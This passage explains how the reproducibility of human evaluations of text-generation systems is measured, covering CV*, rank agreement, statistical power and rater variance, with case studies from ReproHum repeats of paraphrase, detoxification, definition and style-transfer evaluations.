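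QRA++ treats the original score like any other, so when two labs have repeated an experiment, the formula uses all three scores. Belz's reason is that neither repeat alone gives the true picture. But the result no longer shows how far the repeats were from the original. In *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on the fluency of scientific definitions. One system had originally scored 3.71 out of 4. They got 3.02, which gives a CV* of 29.09, and a second lab got 3.12, which by the same formula gives 24.4. The CV* for all three scores is only 19.96, because the two repeats were so close to each other. Belz and colleagues note in the 2025 overview that, for this and other reasons, values based on two scores are not directly comparable with values based on three.

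### Where the scale starts

Without the first step, shifting the scale to start at 0, the readability scores would have a CV* of 20.03. Belz and colleagues' paper and QRA++, which define the method, both require this shift for any scale that does not start at 0. Li and colleagues likewise moved their ratings from 1–4 to 0–3.

The argument for a common zero is that the numbers on a form are arbitrary. Suppose two labs use the same five boxes, but one numbers them 1 to 5 and the other 0 to 4. If the evaluators tick the same boxes, the first lab's mean is one point higher and its unshifted CV* is lower. Belz calculated CV* with and without shifting the scale to start at 0 for the football reports, which evaluators had rated from 1 to 7. The shift raised CV* from 10.98 to 13.19 for clarity and from 13.53 to 16.37 for fluency.

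The shift matters even more on scales with negative numbers. In an experiment on paraphrasing, scores could range from −100 to +100, and one system got 4, 7.26 and 3.56 in three runs. Belz and Thomson add 100 to each score and report a CV* of 2.35. Without the shift, it would be about 50, because the mean is so close to zero. In *Metric Hub*, a library of data quality measures for medical AI, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) also warn about means near zero and advise using the coefficient of variation only on scales with a meaningful zero.

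The shift makes every scale start at zero, but a score of zero doesn't mean the quality being rated is absent. A summary in the lowest box, "barely readable", still has some fluency. CV* also depends on which end of the scale is called zero. The table recalculates CV* from published scores with a different choice of zero. The results, in the last column, do not appear in the original papers.

| Scores | Published CV* | Different choice | Recalculated CV* |
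|---|---|---|---|
| Readability: 4.71, 3.85 | 26.14 | No shift | 20.03 |
| MemSum, average rank: 1.38, 1.27, 1.49 | 35.39 | No shift | 9.7 |
| MemSum, same ranks | 35.39 | Best summary ranked 2 instead of 1 | 21.7 |
| Definitions with errors, first system: 16%, 57% | 111.99 | Count correct definitions: 84%, 43% | 64.4 |
| Definitions with errors, another system: 67%, 54% | 21.42 | Count correct definitions: 33%, 46% | 32.8 |
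| Football reports, correct guesses: 91%, 96.75% | 6.11 | Count wrong guesses: 9%, 3.25% | 93.6 |

Evaluators of MemSum, a summarisation system by Gu and colleagues, ranked its summary and a rival's as 1 or 2. Subtracting 1 from MemSum's average rank gives the share of comparisons in which it came second, which was 38%, 27% and 49%. The researchers could equally have reported the share in which it did not come second, which was 62%, 73% and 51%. Both sets of percentages describe the same judgments, but using the second set lowers CV* from 35.39 to 21.7.

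Neither way of counting is always more favourable. Counting correct definitions instead of errors makes the first system look more reproducible and the other less reproducible.

The football example affects a published conclusion. Evaluators had to guess which team's supporters each report was for, and Belz and colleagues ranked this test among the most reproducible of their 18. If they had counted wrong guesses instead of right ones, it would have been the least reproducible by a wide margin. Someone guessing at random between two teams would be right half the time, so 50% is arguably a better zero point than either no right guesses or no wrong ones. Measuring from 50% gives a CV* of 13.1, almost the same as for clarity.

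A statistical critique, *Histogram lies about distribution shape* (2021), traces such oddities to the way the coefficient mixes a measure of spread with a measure of location. Adding a constant to all the scores changes the coefficient, though multiplying them all by the same number does not. As a result, systems with low scores tend to look less reproducible. In the readability experiment, the baseline system's score fell by 0.94, from 4.08 to 3.14, while the score of Yao and colleagues' own system fell by 0.86. The baseline's drop was only 9% larger, but its CV* of 35.91 was 37% higher.

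Dividing the gap by the length of the scale would avoid this. The readability scores would differ by 22% of the scale, and the first system's error rates by 41% however they were counted. CV* is safest for comparing experiments whose scales have the same form and direction, but scales often differ when researchers pool many studies. Neither calculation accounts for how far apart the systems are, so neither can show whether a difference between labs is large enough to change the ranking.

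### Rankings with few systems

Correlations and *P* are calculated across systems, but most of these experiments have only a few systems. With two, a correlation can only be 1 or −1 (unless they tie), because a straight line passes through any two points. For MemSum and its rival, the correlation shows only whether the same system came first both times.

With three systems and no ties, Spearman's ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a repeat that ranked the systems at random would match the original order one time in six. *P* has the same problem because the three comparisons behind a result of 3 out of 3 are not independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. Six systems can be ranked in 720 orders, so a perfect match is much less likely to occur by chance.

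Pearson's *r* can take any value between −1 and 1, which makes it look more precise. Li and colleagues got 0.987 for their three systems and called it unreliable because of the small sample. They were right to be cautious, because three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in ten.

*P* also gives every pair the same weight. In an experiment on the clarity of generated texts, six systems originally scored between 4.90 and 5.42 out of 7. The repeat's scores were very close, with a mean CV* of 3.44, but Belz and Thomson found that only 12 of the 15 pairs kept their order. One of the other three pairs had originally scored 4.90 and 4.93. Few readers would have relied on that difference, yet its reversal lowers *P* as much as a reversal between the best and worst systems would. *P* would be closer to what most papers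 claim if it counted only the differences that the original paper called significant.

### When the measures disagree

The readability experiment has a medium CV* but identical rankings:

| Output | Original | Repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |
| Yao and colleagues' system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| Baseline system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |

The new evaluators were stricter about all three kinds of output but ranked them in the same order. The mean CV* is 25.85, *P* is 1 and *r* is 0.99. Belz and colleagues conclude from the rankings and correlations that the study has excellent reproducibility. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to find out which system writes more readable questions, but it would not support a claim that the system's output is almost perfectly readable.

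The original paper on scientific definitions concluded that one system was significantly more fluent than two others, and that its output was close to "very" fluent. When Li and colleagues repeated the evaluation, they confirmed the first conclusion but not the second, since the system's score fell from 3.71 to 3.02.

A repeat's scores can easily be close to the originals while its ranking differs, if the systems are close to each other. Belz and colleagues write that in ReproNLP they have never seen an excellent mean CV* together with terrible correlations, and that this is what one would expect. In the imaginary fluency study, however, the repeat that put B ahead (3.67 for A and 3.75 for B) would have a CV* of about 12 for A and 9.5 for B, but *P* would be 0. With the stricter group, whose scores were each a point below the originals, CV* would be about 40 and 50, but *P* would be 1. The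 text simplification study in the 2021 shared task had close scores but a different order.

A lab should therefore choose the measure that fits the original claim. If the claim is that A is better than B, the lab should use *P*, ideally with some indication of the size of the difference. CV* is more relevant when a paper relies on the score itself, or when later researchers want to compare a new system with the published score without rerunning the old one.

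### How close is close enough?

Belz and Thomson proposed three bands for human evaluations in 2024, and the 2025 overview repeats them:

| CV* | Degree of reproducibility |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Good |
| About 10 to about 30 | Medium |
| Above about 30 | Poor |

The bands are based on the CV* values that reproductions had produced by then, but the choice of cut-offs is not explained. The bands therefore show how a result compares with other reproductions in the field, but not whether a CV* of 9 or 35 is large enough to affect a paper's conclusions.

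The boundaries are also loose. In the QRA++ paper, Belz puts the limit for good reproducibility at about 12 instead of 10 when both experiments used the same outputs and had the same main properties. The 2025 overview describes the CV* values for MemSum and its rival as medium, although both are above 30. With the unshifted scores, MemSum would fall in the "good" band. Because the label depends so much on the choice of zero, it should not be given much weight on its own.

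For comparison, Belz cites typical coefficients of variation from other fields: below 10% for laboratory tests of enzymes, 20–50% for tests on living cells and animals, and more than 300% for tests that measure the amount of virus in a sample.

For automatic metrics, she suggests a limit of about 1. Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, reran an automatic evaluation of systems that control the topic, sentiment and toxicity of text. The average CV* was 1.15 for control of one attribute and 1.40 for several, and all 31 comparisons between systems came out the same way as in the original. The limit of 1 does not strictly apply because they regenerated the outputs. They add that the CV* between a human evaluation and a single repeat is very rarely below 5.

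### What to expect from similar experiments

Under QRA++, how close a repeat's results should be to the original's depends on how similar the two experiments are. Belz lists 22 properties to compare, including the number and type of evaluators, their training, the exact question and the tool used to collect the answers; 18 of the 22 come from the HEDS datasheet. If the results differ even though all these properties match, the experiment may have a reproducibility problem. The more properties differ, the more the results are expected to differ.

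Belz acknowledges that no objective basis exists yet for choosing these properties, and treats the list as a way to set how strict the assessment is. The list omits, for example, the order in which evaluators see the items. QRA++ also has no formula for calculating an expected CV* from the number of differences, so a lab that changed two properties cannot calculate how much variation to allow for.

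Automatic scores illustrate this best because researchers can change one thing at a time. In 2022, Belz and colleagues compared several runs of a text simplification system. When the outputs were the same, one metric, SARI, gave identical scores, so its CV* was 0. When teams reran the system to produce new outputs, the CV* rose to 3.11. The system's code and the scoring script had not changed, so the increase came from using different computers and supporting software.

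In the QRA++ paper, Belz applies the full set of measures to three cases. The largest is the essay-scoring paper, with 11 versions of a system and eight sets of automatic scores. Four of these sets used the same test data and random seed, which fixes the random choices a program makes. The other four did not:

| Measure | Same data and seed | Different data and seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CV* | 8.7 | 14.9 |
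| Kendall's *W* | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| *P* | 0.71 | 0.56 |

All three measures are better for the more similar experiments, as Belz expected. CV* also varied with the type of system and was 3.88 for versions that relied on parts of speech but above 18 for some of those using features such as essay length and errors. But this is the only one of the three cases that tests the link between similarity and closeness, and it involves no human evaluators.

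Belz's second case is a study of news headlines with two quality criteria. A lab in Cape Town repeated it. For social acceptability, the mean CV* was 10.46 and two of the three pairs of systems kept their order. For overall quality, the mean CV* was 44.83 and all three pairs reversed. Averaging the two gives a CV* of 27.65, which falls in the medium band and describes neither criterion. Belz therefore recommends judging each criterion separately, even within one study.

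The remaining case is the fluency experiment that both Li and colleagues and the second lab repeated. Mean CV* was 26.87, and all three runs ranked the systems in the same order. Belz states that the listed properties were identical in all three runs and concludes that the design has medium reproducibility for individual scores.

Li and colleagues, however, describe differences in at least three of those properties. One of the two original evaluators was an author of the paper, but neither of the new ones was. The original evaluators had some training, but the paper did not describe it, so the new ones had none. The original website was no longer accessible, and the lab used a different survey tool. One new evaluator also considered factual accuracy when judging fluency, which the original evaluators probably did not do because they judged accuracy in a separate task. Under QRA++, these differences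 should have changed the scores somewhat, so the medium CV* is weaker evidence of a problem with the design than it would be if the conditions had been the same.

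## How much two runs should differ by chance

CV* measures how much two labs' scores differ, but not how much they would differ by chance if both labs did everything right. Some difference is unavoidable because each lab asks only a few people, and people rate differently. To estimate this difference, statisticians split a rating into parts and work out how much each part would change from one run to the next.

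### Four sources of variation

In the imaginary fluency study, one evaluator's rating of one summary is

*y* = *s* + *i* + *l* + *p* + *e*

where *s* is the system's true average. The other terms are the sources of variation:

| Term | Source | Example | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i* | Item | System A happens to do well on article 3 | More items |
| *l* | Leniency | One evaluator gives every summary about half a point more than most people would | More evaluators |
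| *p* | Liking for a system | One evaluator enjoys A's short sentences | More evaluators |
| *e* | Inconsistency | The same person would give a summary 4 today and 3 next week | More ratings |

A repeat that uses the original summaries has the same *i*, so the choice of items adds nothing to the gap between the two runs. That choice still affects whether the conclusion would hold for other articles.

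The term *e* also includes effects specific to one person and one text, such as an evaluator's dislike of a certain word. To separate these effects from real inconsistency, researchers would have to ask the same person to rate the same summary twice, which they rarely do.

### Leniency

Suppose that leniency varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and that each run uses three people.

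1. The average leniency of three people varies by 0.6 / √3 = 0.35.
2. Both runs vary by that amount, so the gap between them varies by 0.35 × √2 = 0.49.

About a third of such pairs of runs would give system A scores more than 0.49 apart, and one pair in 20 would be more than 0.96 apart. Rating 400 articles instead of four would not narrow the gap, because a harsh evaluator is harsh about all of them. Halving the gap would take 12 evaluators per run.

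If A scored 4.25 in one run and 3.76 in the other, CV* would be about 16. That falls in the "medium" band, although neither lab made a mistake.

The 0.6 is probably somewhat high. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated these sources of variation from six large sets of ratings. On a five-point scale, their figures for leniency run from 0 to 0.44. The zeros are probably too low, because the model also gives each person a separate term for each system, which can absorb general harshness. If leniency had a standard deviation of 0.4, the gap between two runs of three people each would have a standard deviation of 0.33, and a gap of that size would give a CV* of about 11.

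Leniency affects rankings much less than scores. If the same three people rate both systems, a harsh evaluator lowers A and B equally, so the difference between them stays the same. Scores can therefore change a lot between runs without changing the ranking. If different people rated each system, leniency would add its 0.49 to the difference between A and B within a single run.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated studies by drawing subsets of nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators who had checked translations for errors. They counted how often every significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction in another. For English–German, this happened about twice as often when the same person rated all systems' translations of a document as when translations were assigned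 freely.

### Liking for particular systems

An evaluator who prefers A's style raises A without raising B, so this does not cancel. If *m* evaluators each rate *n* items from both systems, the measured lead of A over B varies between runs by

√(σ*ₚ*² / *m* + 2σ*ₑ*² / *mn*)

where σ*ₚ* is the standard deviation between people in how much they prefer A to B, and σ*ₑ* is that of *e* in a single rating. Card and colleagues' "high variance" setting, which they consider typical of most of their datasets, corresponds to about 0.44 and 1.04 on a five-point scale. The formula then gives these chances that a run would put B ahead when A is really better:

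| Evaluators | Items | A's true lead is 0.5 | A's true lead is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 16% | 34% |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 23% |
| 3 | Unlimited | 2% | 22% |
| 12 | 100 | Under 0.1% | 7% |

Increasing the number of items from four to 100 greatly reduces the chance variation between runs, but after that only adding evaluators reduces it much further. With three evaluators, 100 items and a true lead of 0.2, two faultless runs would disagree about which system is better roughly 35% of the time.

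System rankings can be stable even when evaluators disagree about individual texts. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 people rate the coherence of summaries from five sources. Agreement on individual summaries was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22. They then repeatedly split the study into halves that shared no evaluators or articles, and the system scores from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.96. But each half had about 30 evaluators, ten times as many as a typical study, and the systems' average scores ranged from 3.52 to 5.25 out of 7. We can't expect the same stability from a study in which three evaluators compare two similar systems.

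### Statistical power

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real one exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. To estimate power, Card and colleagues assume a true difference and a size for each source of variation, simulate many studies, and count how many find a significant difference in the right direction.

In their simplest example, which uses preferences rather than ratings, 65% of all people prefer system B to system A. A study that asks 100 people has a power of over 80%, but one that asks 25 has only about 30%. Most repeats with 25 people would therefore miss a real preference. Far fewer would reverse it, since B would still win a majority in about 94% of the repeats.

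Low power also makes published differences too large. With 25 people, a result is significant only if at least 18 (72%) choose the same system. Every significant result in B's favour therefore overstates the true 65%. If journals mostly publish significant results, a careful repeat will usually find a smaller difference than the original, even if nobody did anything wrong.

For ratings, Card and colleagues examined the most common design at EMNLP 2019, which had three evaluators and 100 items. In the high variance setting, this design had too little power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 of the scale's length, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale, so the half-point lead in the imaginary study would be too small to detect reliably. Even with low variance, detecting a lead of 0.2 points required at least ten ratings for each of 100 items.

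Results for summarisation are similar. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimates that, for two systems a point or two apart on an automatic measure, a human evaluation has a power of about 0.20 with 100 items and 0.50 with 500. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) adds that the evaluations in most papers lose further power because they treat ratings as evenly spaced numbers, although the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

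Card and colleagues recommend running a power analysis before collecting ratings, using more people and items, and sharing the raw data. Mei and colleagues found that power analyses were still extremely rare in the recent papers they reviewed.

### Why three people are not 300 ratings

Common significance tests assume that every rating is independent. If three people each rate 100 summaries from A and B, such a test counts 300 independent comparisons, even though they reflect only three people's preferences. With the high variance figures, the test would put the standard error of A's lead at about 0.09, but the correct value is about 0.27.

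Steen and Markert simulated systems that were equally good, so a test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in 5% of trials. With three evaluators in total, the usual tests found one in about 40%. Some original findings may be false positives, in which case a repeat that finds no difference would be right. Steen and Markert recommend either mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between evaluators separately, or designs that let researchers average the ratings into independent groups.

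*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in data on offensive and unsafe text. In one dataset, each group of people had rated a batch of 20 comments. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect that one model was less accurate than another, but it took 2,500 when the simulation kept each group with its batch. Few datasets allow this check, because most do not record which ratings came from the same person.

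### GENIE and the choice between more items and more ratings

*GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports an early attempt to measure variation between runs directly. GENIE was a set of public leaderboards that sent systems' outputs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. To design it, the team had three workers judge each of a system's answers to 360 science questions, then repeated this on two other weekdays.

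The average scores were broadly stable across the three days. It made little difference whether workers chose from two options or five, or whether the team averaged the answers or took a majority vote. The largest improvement came from collecting one rating per item on three times as many items, instead of three ratings per item.

The three runs used the same platform, form and starting hour, so they probably varied less than runs at different labs would. The test also covered only one system, so it could not show whether rankings were stable. On the leaderboards, systems arrived at different times and could get different workers, and differences in those workers' leniency would not cancel out. A few careless workers could add more variation, since the team had seen such workers complete up to half of the tasks. In one translation evaluation, the team used test questions to find and remove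 five of 88 workers.

Riley and colleagues, and Steen and Markert, also favour one rating per item when the budget is fixed. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict them. In its simulations, even 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few, and up to 100 ratings each for fewer items could be a better use of the same budget.

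The two recommendations apply to different questions. Homan and colleagues test which of two models comes closer to people's ratings of each item, so they need to measure those ratings accurately. A study that tests which system has the higher average does not need an accurate score for any single summary. Card and colleagues' advice to use more people per item is also compatible with one rating per item, because every person rates every item in their simulations and extra ratings therefore always come from extra people. When others will repeat a study with new evaluators, the total number of people matters most, so one would expect studies with more evaluators to reproduce better.

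### When disagreement is not error

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) question the assumption made so far, that a system has one true average score which evaluators miss by varying amounts. They argue that people often disagree because their experience differs, and that some tasks have no single correct answer. An evaluator whose scores are far from the average may be careless, or may belong to a community that understands the text better than the other evaluators do.

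The setting can change sincere answers too. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule prohibited. So two labs that explained a study's purpose differently could get different results from equally careful evaluators.

On this view, if students in Prague and linguists in Zurich give different scores, both sets may be accurate. Researchers must therefore state which population their result describes. Otherwise, they could excuse any failed reproduction by pointing to the new evaluators. Fleisig and colleagues advise researchers to decide whose views they want, recruit a representative sample of those people, and report how they selected them. An unqualified claim that "people" find A more fluent applies to both Prague and Zurich, so a different result in either place counts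 against it.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) similarly argues that studies using language models as raters should state whether their scores describe only the panel that produced them or raters in general, because scores look more reliable when they describe only the panel. If three linguistics students rate enough summaries, their ratings can establish very precisely what those three think, but not what linguistics students in general think.

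Showing that two populations differ takes far more people than most studies have. If leniency has a standard deviation of 0.6 and two populations' averages differ by 0.3, a study would need about 63 people from each to detect the difference with 80% power. With three from each, a difference of that size would be indistinguishable from chance variation. Asking some people to rate the same items twice would at least show how much of the disagreement comes from raters' own inconsistency. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) formally separates a person's stable answers from errors in a particular rating.

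### Which run was wrong?

A repeat can disagree with the original by chance, even if neither is wrong. The fluency scores for scientific definitions fell from 3.71 to 3.02 out of 4, with two evaluators in each run. If the standard deviation of leniency between evaluators were 0.6, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time; if it were 0.4, about 8% of the time. Without knowing which value is closer to the truth, we cannot tell whether the drop needs an explanation.

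The original ratings are rarely enough to estimate precisely how much evaluators vary. Suppose three evaluators' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6. Assuming a normal distribution, the exact 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation among people in general runs from 0.3 to 3.8, an upper limit larger than a five-point scale allows. Researchers can borrow estimates from larger studies, as Card and colleagues did, but those studies may have had different tasks and evaluators.

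A further repeat helps, though Belz notes that two repeats can also differ widely. The original result is more likely to be exaggerated than the repeat, because authors may have published it because the difference was large, whereas ReproHum's labs reported their results whatever they were. To show that a particular original is exaggerated, researchers need evidence of a specific fault, such as a script that showed evaluators the wrong system's texts.

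## Five studies repeated by independent labs

Five of ReproHum's studies show how much results can differ when an evaluation is repeated, and how hard it is to explain the differences. The number of evaluators comes from Belz and colleagues.

| Original study | What evaluators judged | Evaluators: original / repeats | Did the result hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and Lapata (2021) | Which paraphrase kept the meaning | Unknown / 120, 120 | Yes, at both labs |
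| Liu and colleagues (2021) | Which continuation was more fluent | Unknown / 96, 90 | The labs disagreed |
| August and colleagues (2022) | How fluent a definition was | 2 / 2, 2 | Ranking yes, scores no |
| August and colleagues (2022) | Whether a definition had factual errors | 2 / 2 | No |
| Reif and colleagues (2022) | How much meaning a rewrite kept | 6 / 6 | No |
| Gu and colleagues (2022) | Which summary was better | 4 / 4, 4 | At one lab |

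### Paraphrases: a success with easy choices

Tom Hosking and Mirella Lapata built Separator, a system that rewords questions. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a question with two rewordings by different systems and chose the one closer in meaning to the original. Four systems make six pairs, so 200 questions gave 1,200 comparisons, and three workers judged each comparison. A system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

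Steen and Markert (2025), in *ReproHum #0744-02*, repeated the experiment at Heidelberg University. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *Investigating the Reproducibility of Semantic Preservation Human Evaluations*, repeated it at the University of Illinois Chicago. Both labs had the original comparisons and form, which the original authors had given to ReproHum but never published. They recruited on Prolific and limited each person to one batch of 30 comparisons. They asked only about meaning, while the original workers had also judged fluency and difference in wording on the same form.

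| System | Original | Heidelberg | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Separator | −6 | −3 | 1.4 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −9 | −13.4 |
| DiPS | −39 | −46 | −45 |

All six pairs of systems kept their order at both labs, and the mean CV* was 4.11. Changing the platform evidently did little harm to reproducibility, even though 79% of Heidelberg's evaluators lived in the UK and most Mechanical Turk workers are American.

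Steen and Markert attributed much of this success to the systems. VAE, a simplified version of Separator, returned the question unchanged 46% of the time, which preserves the meaning perfectly. The other systems did so 2% to 12% of the time. DiPS often replaced words with a placeholder.

To test how much of the ratings these obvious differences could explain, Steen and Markert replaced the evaluators with a simple rule. It picked an exact copy of the question if there was one, otherwise the output without a placeholder, and otherwise chose at random. The rule gave VAE a very high score and DiPS a very low one, much as people had. But it put Latent BoW slightly ahead of Separator, so people were presumably responding to something else in that comparison.

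That comparison was important to the original paper, which concluded that Separator kept the meaning better than Latent BoW and DiPS. Heidelberg's evaluators preferred Separator to Latent BoW only 53.2% of the time, and the difference in scores was not significant. In Chicago the difference was larger and significant. So the experiment is good evidence that evaluators can reliably spot a copied question or a missing word, but weaker evidence that they would agree about two competent paraphrases. Both labs also used the original 200 questions, and Steen and Markert expect more variation with a new sample.

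### DExperts: one set of results, two kinds of claim

Liu and colleagues compared DExperts, their method for avoiding toxic text, with four alternatives. Workers read the start of a text with two continuations and chose the more fluent, the less toxic and the more relevant, or answered that the two were equal. ReproHum selected the fluency question, but the Santiago lab kept all three. This table shows its fluency results as percentages of answers:

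| Alternative | Original: DExperts / equal / alternative | Santiago: DExperts / equal / alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 35 / 32 / 33 |
| DAPT | 26 / 39 / 35 | 30 / 29 / 41 |
| PPLM | 37 / 33 / 31 | 39 / 28 / 33 |
| GeDi | 36 / 35 / 28 | 36 / 29 / 35 |

The new evaluators chose "equal" less often in every comparison. DExperts still lost to DAPT and beat PPLM, but its lead over GeDi shrank from eight percentage points to one. The original paper's only conclusion about fluency was that DExperts matched GPT-2. The new figures of 35% and 33% are consistent with that, since a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

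González-Corbelle and colleagues found no major differences from the original scores and concluded that the evaluation was reproducible. The second lab, with 96 evaluators, reached the opposite conclusion. Its scores seem to have been further from the originals. Belz and colleagues give a mean CV* of 34.55 for that lab, while the 12 fluency percentages from Santiago have an average CV* of 14.6, though the two averages may not cover the same set of percentages. The mean CV* across all three runs is 21.99.

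Santiago's favourable verdict also sits oddly with its results on toxicity, which was the point of DExperts. Liu and colleagues had reported that evaluators chose DExperts as less toxic more often than every alternative. In Santiago this held for only two of the four:

| Alternative | Original: DExperts less toxic / alternative less toxic | Santiago: DExperts less toxic / alternative less toxic |
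|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21% / 11% | 25% / 20% |
| DAPT | 18% / 15% | 17% / 25% |
| PPLM | 23% / 14% | 26% / 17% |
| GeDi | 20% / 16% | 20% / 20% |

DExperts went from three points ahead of DAPT to eight points behind. Each comparison used 720 judgments. If these judgments were independent, the 11-point swing would be more than three times the standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Individual scores changed only moderately, but enough to overturn part of the main claim.

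The change of evaluators may have contributed. A few workers could have supplied much of the original data, whereas each person in Santiago did only 32 comparisons. Without the original workers' individual answers, nobody can check whether a few of them often chose "equal".

### Definitions: the same ranking for fluency, but not for errors

August and colleagues tested three ways of generating definitions of scientific terms. Their own system, the reranker, generated 100 candidate definitions and used a classifier to choose one. They compared it with GeDi and a version of DExperts. Each system produced two definitions for each of 50 terms, one in simple language and one in technical language, which made 300 definitions. Two people judged all of them for each criterion.

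| System | Fluency, 1–4: original / Groningen | Both evaluators found an error: original / Bucharest | At least one did: original / Bucharest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 3.71 / 3.02 | 16% / 57% | 38% / 78% |
| GeDi | 3.20 / 2.40 | 33% / 51% | 52% / 78% |
| DExperts | 2.33 / 1.81 | 67% / 54% | 86% / 78% |

To rate fluency, Li and colleagues recruited a doctoral student in NLP and a linguistics researcher at the University of Groningen. Both were stricter than the original evaluators on all three systems, and the reranker's lead over GeDi grew slightly, from 0.51 points to 0.62. These scores are roughly what a difference in leniency would produce.

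The lab never saw the original instructions for the fluency task. It had screenshots from a different task, and it wrote its own examples of fluent and unfluent definitions. Its evaluators said that stray punctuation had lowered their scores for some definitions that otherwise read well, and one found the idea of fluency very ambiguous. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) fell from 0.63 in the original study to 0.45. Li and colleagues suspect that it fell because the training was missing and because one of the original evaluators was an author of the paper.

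A second lab, led by Emiel van Miltenburg, got almost the same score for the reranker, 3.12. It found the reranker significantly more fluent than the other two systems, and its evaluators also agreed less than the original ones. Two strict pairs are less likely to be a coincidence than one, but both labs lacked some of the original details, so their results could have a shared cause other than chance.

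The repeat of the factual error experiment went much worse. Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0033-05*, recruited two doctoral students in psychology at the University of Bucharest, both fluent but non-native English speakers. The students judged whether each definition contained factually incorrect information, and could look things up online. The original website was no longer available, so the lab rebuilt the form from screenshots.

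In the original study, the reranker had far fewer errors than DExperts. In the Bucharest reproduction, the three systems ranged from 51% to 57%, and the reranker had the most definitions that both evaluators marked as wrong. With only 100 definitions per system, that range is too narrow to rank the systems.

The new evaluators' alpha was 0.466, lower than the original 0.59 but well above chance, which does not fit with guessing. They often objected to the same definitions, though these were spread almost evenly across the three systems. Perhaps they shared a standard that the original evaluators did not. In their feedback, the Bucharest evaluators said they had struggled with incomplete definitions and slight inaccuracies. If they counted a vague or oversimplified definition as wrong, a short, readable definition from the reranker could fail even if everything in it was true.

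The instructions gave evaluators two examples of clear errors, such as calling a transformer a type of cheese, but no example of garbled text. One DExperts definition of distributed computing begins "An Internet-driven by-computing that portion of different computers". An evaluator could call that false, or could decide that it states no fact that could be false.

The evaluators also worked quickly, reporting about three hours on the task when the lab had allowed six. That is about 36 seconds per definition, which leaves little time to check an unfamiliar term.

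Florescu and colleagues also tried evaluators with more relevant knowledge. Two medical students judged 174 medical definitions and agreed better, with an alpha of 0.682. Two physicists, one of them a student, judged 42 physics definitions and reached 0.790. The physicists both found errors in 93% of the definitions. The lab concluded that only experts should do this work. But it did not report the experts' answers separately for each system, so we cannot tell whether those answers would have produced the original ranking.

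### Style transfer: from best to worst

Reif and colleagues used language models to rewrite sentences in a different style. In the experiment that ReproHum chose, six systems had made 50 sentences more positive. Evaluators used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much of the original meaning each rewrite kept, apart from the intended change in style. (One of the "systems" was the paper's authors, who wrote their own versions.)

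The original evaluators were six professionals who rated ten practice examples and could ask the researchers questions before starting. In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) at Charles University in Prague had no access to these evaluators, so they recruited six crowdworkers on Prolific and left out the practice session. They also had to rebuild the evaluation form. The original paper gave its scores only as a bar chart, so they recovered the numbers by counting pixels.

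| System | Original | Prague |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 90.3 | 45.6 |
| Unsupervised translation | 86.8 | 73.4 |
| Augmented zero-shot (the paper's main method) | 86.5 | 65.0 |
| Dual RL | 85.3 | 68.3 |
| Human | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Zero-shot | 69.7 | 49.7 |

Only six of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order, but the disagreement was less widespread than this count suggests. Five of the nine failures occurred because Paraphrase fell from first to last. The other four all involve systems whose original scores were within 1.5 points of each other, or about five pixels on the chart.

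The original paper concluded that its method was comparable to human writing and to the two earlier systems, unsupervised translation and Dual RL. In Prague, the method scored about ten points below the human versions. It also scored below both earlier systems, though only slightly below Dual RL.

Onderková and colleagues think the missing practice session was a likely cause. The task is confusing because making a sentence more positive usually changes its meaning, and evaluators have to ignore that change while noticing any others. The crowdworkers barely agreed with each other (alpha was 0.103), and removing any one of them made little difference. The original paper did not report agreement, so nobody knows whether the practice session had produced a shared understanding of the task. Onderková and colleagues also suggest that people may expect more from AI now than in 2021.

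Higher expectations could explain why every score fell, but not why Paraphrase fell by 45 points and unsupervised translation by only 13. Paraphrase differed from the others in that its instructions asked the language model only to paraphrase the sentence, not to make it more positive. Evaluators who understood the question would have had no reason to penalise this, but any who thought they were judging whether the rewrite had worked might have given low scores to paraphrases that were no more positive than the original. This is only a guess, but someone could test it by checking whether the lowest of the existing scores went to such paraphrases.

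A data error is a less likely explanation. Nine sets of ratings were corrupted when the form saved them, but every item kept at least one rating. The lab estimates that the loss increased the uncertainty of the averages by only 3.5%.

### Summaries: a reversal that hardly was one

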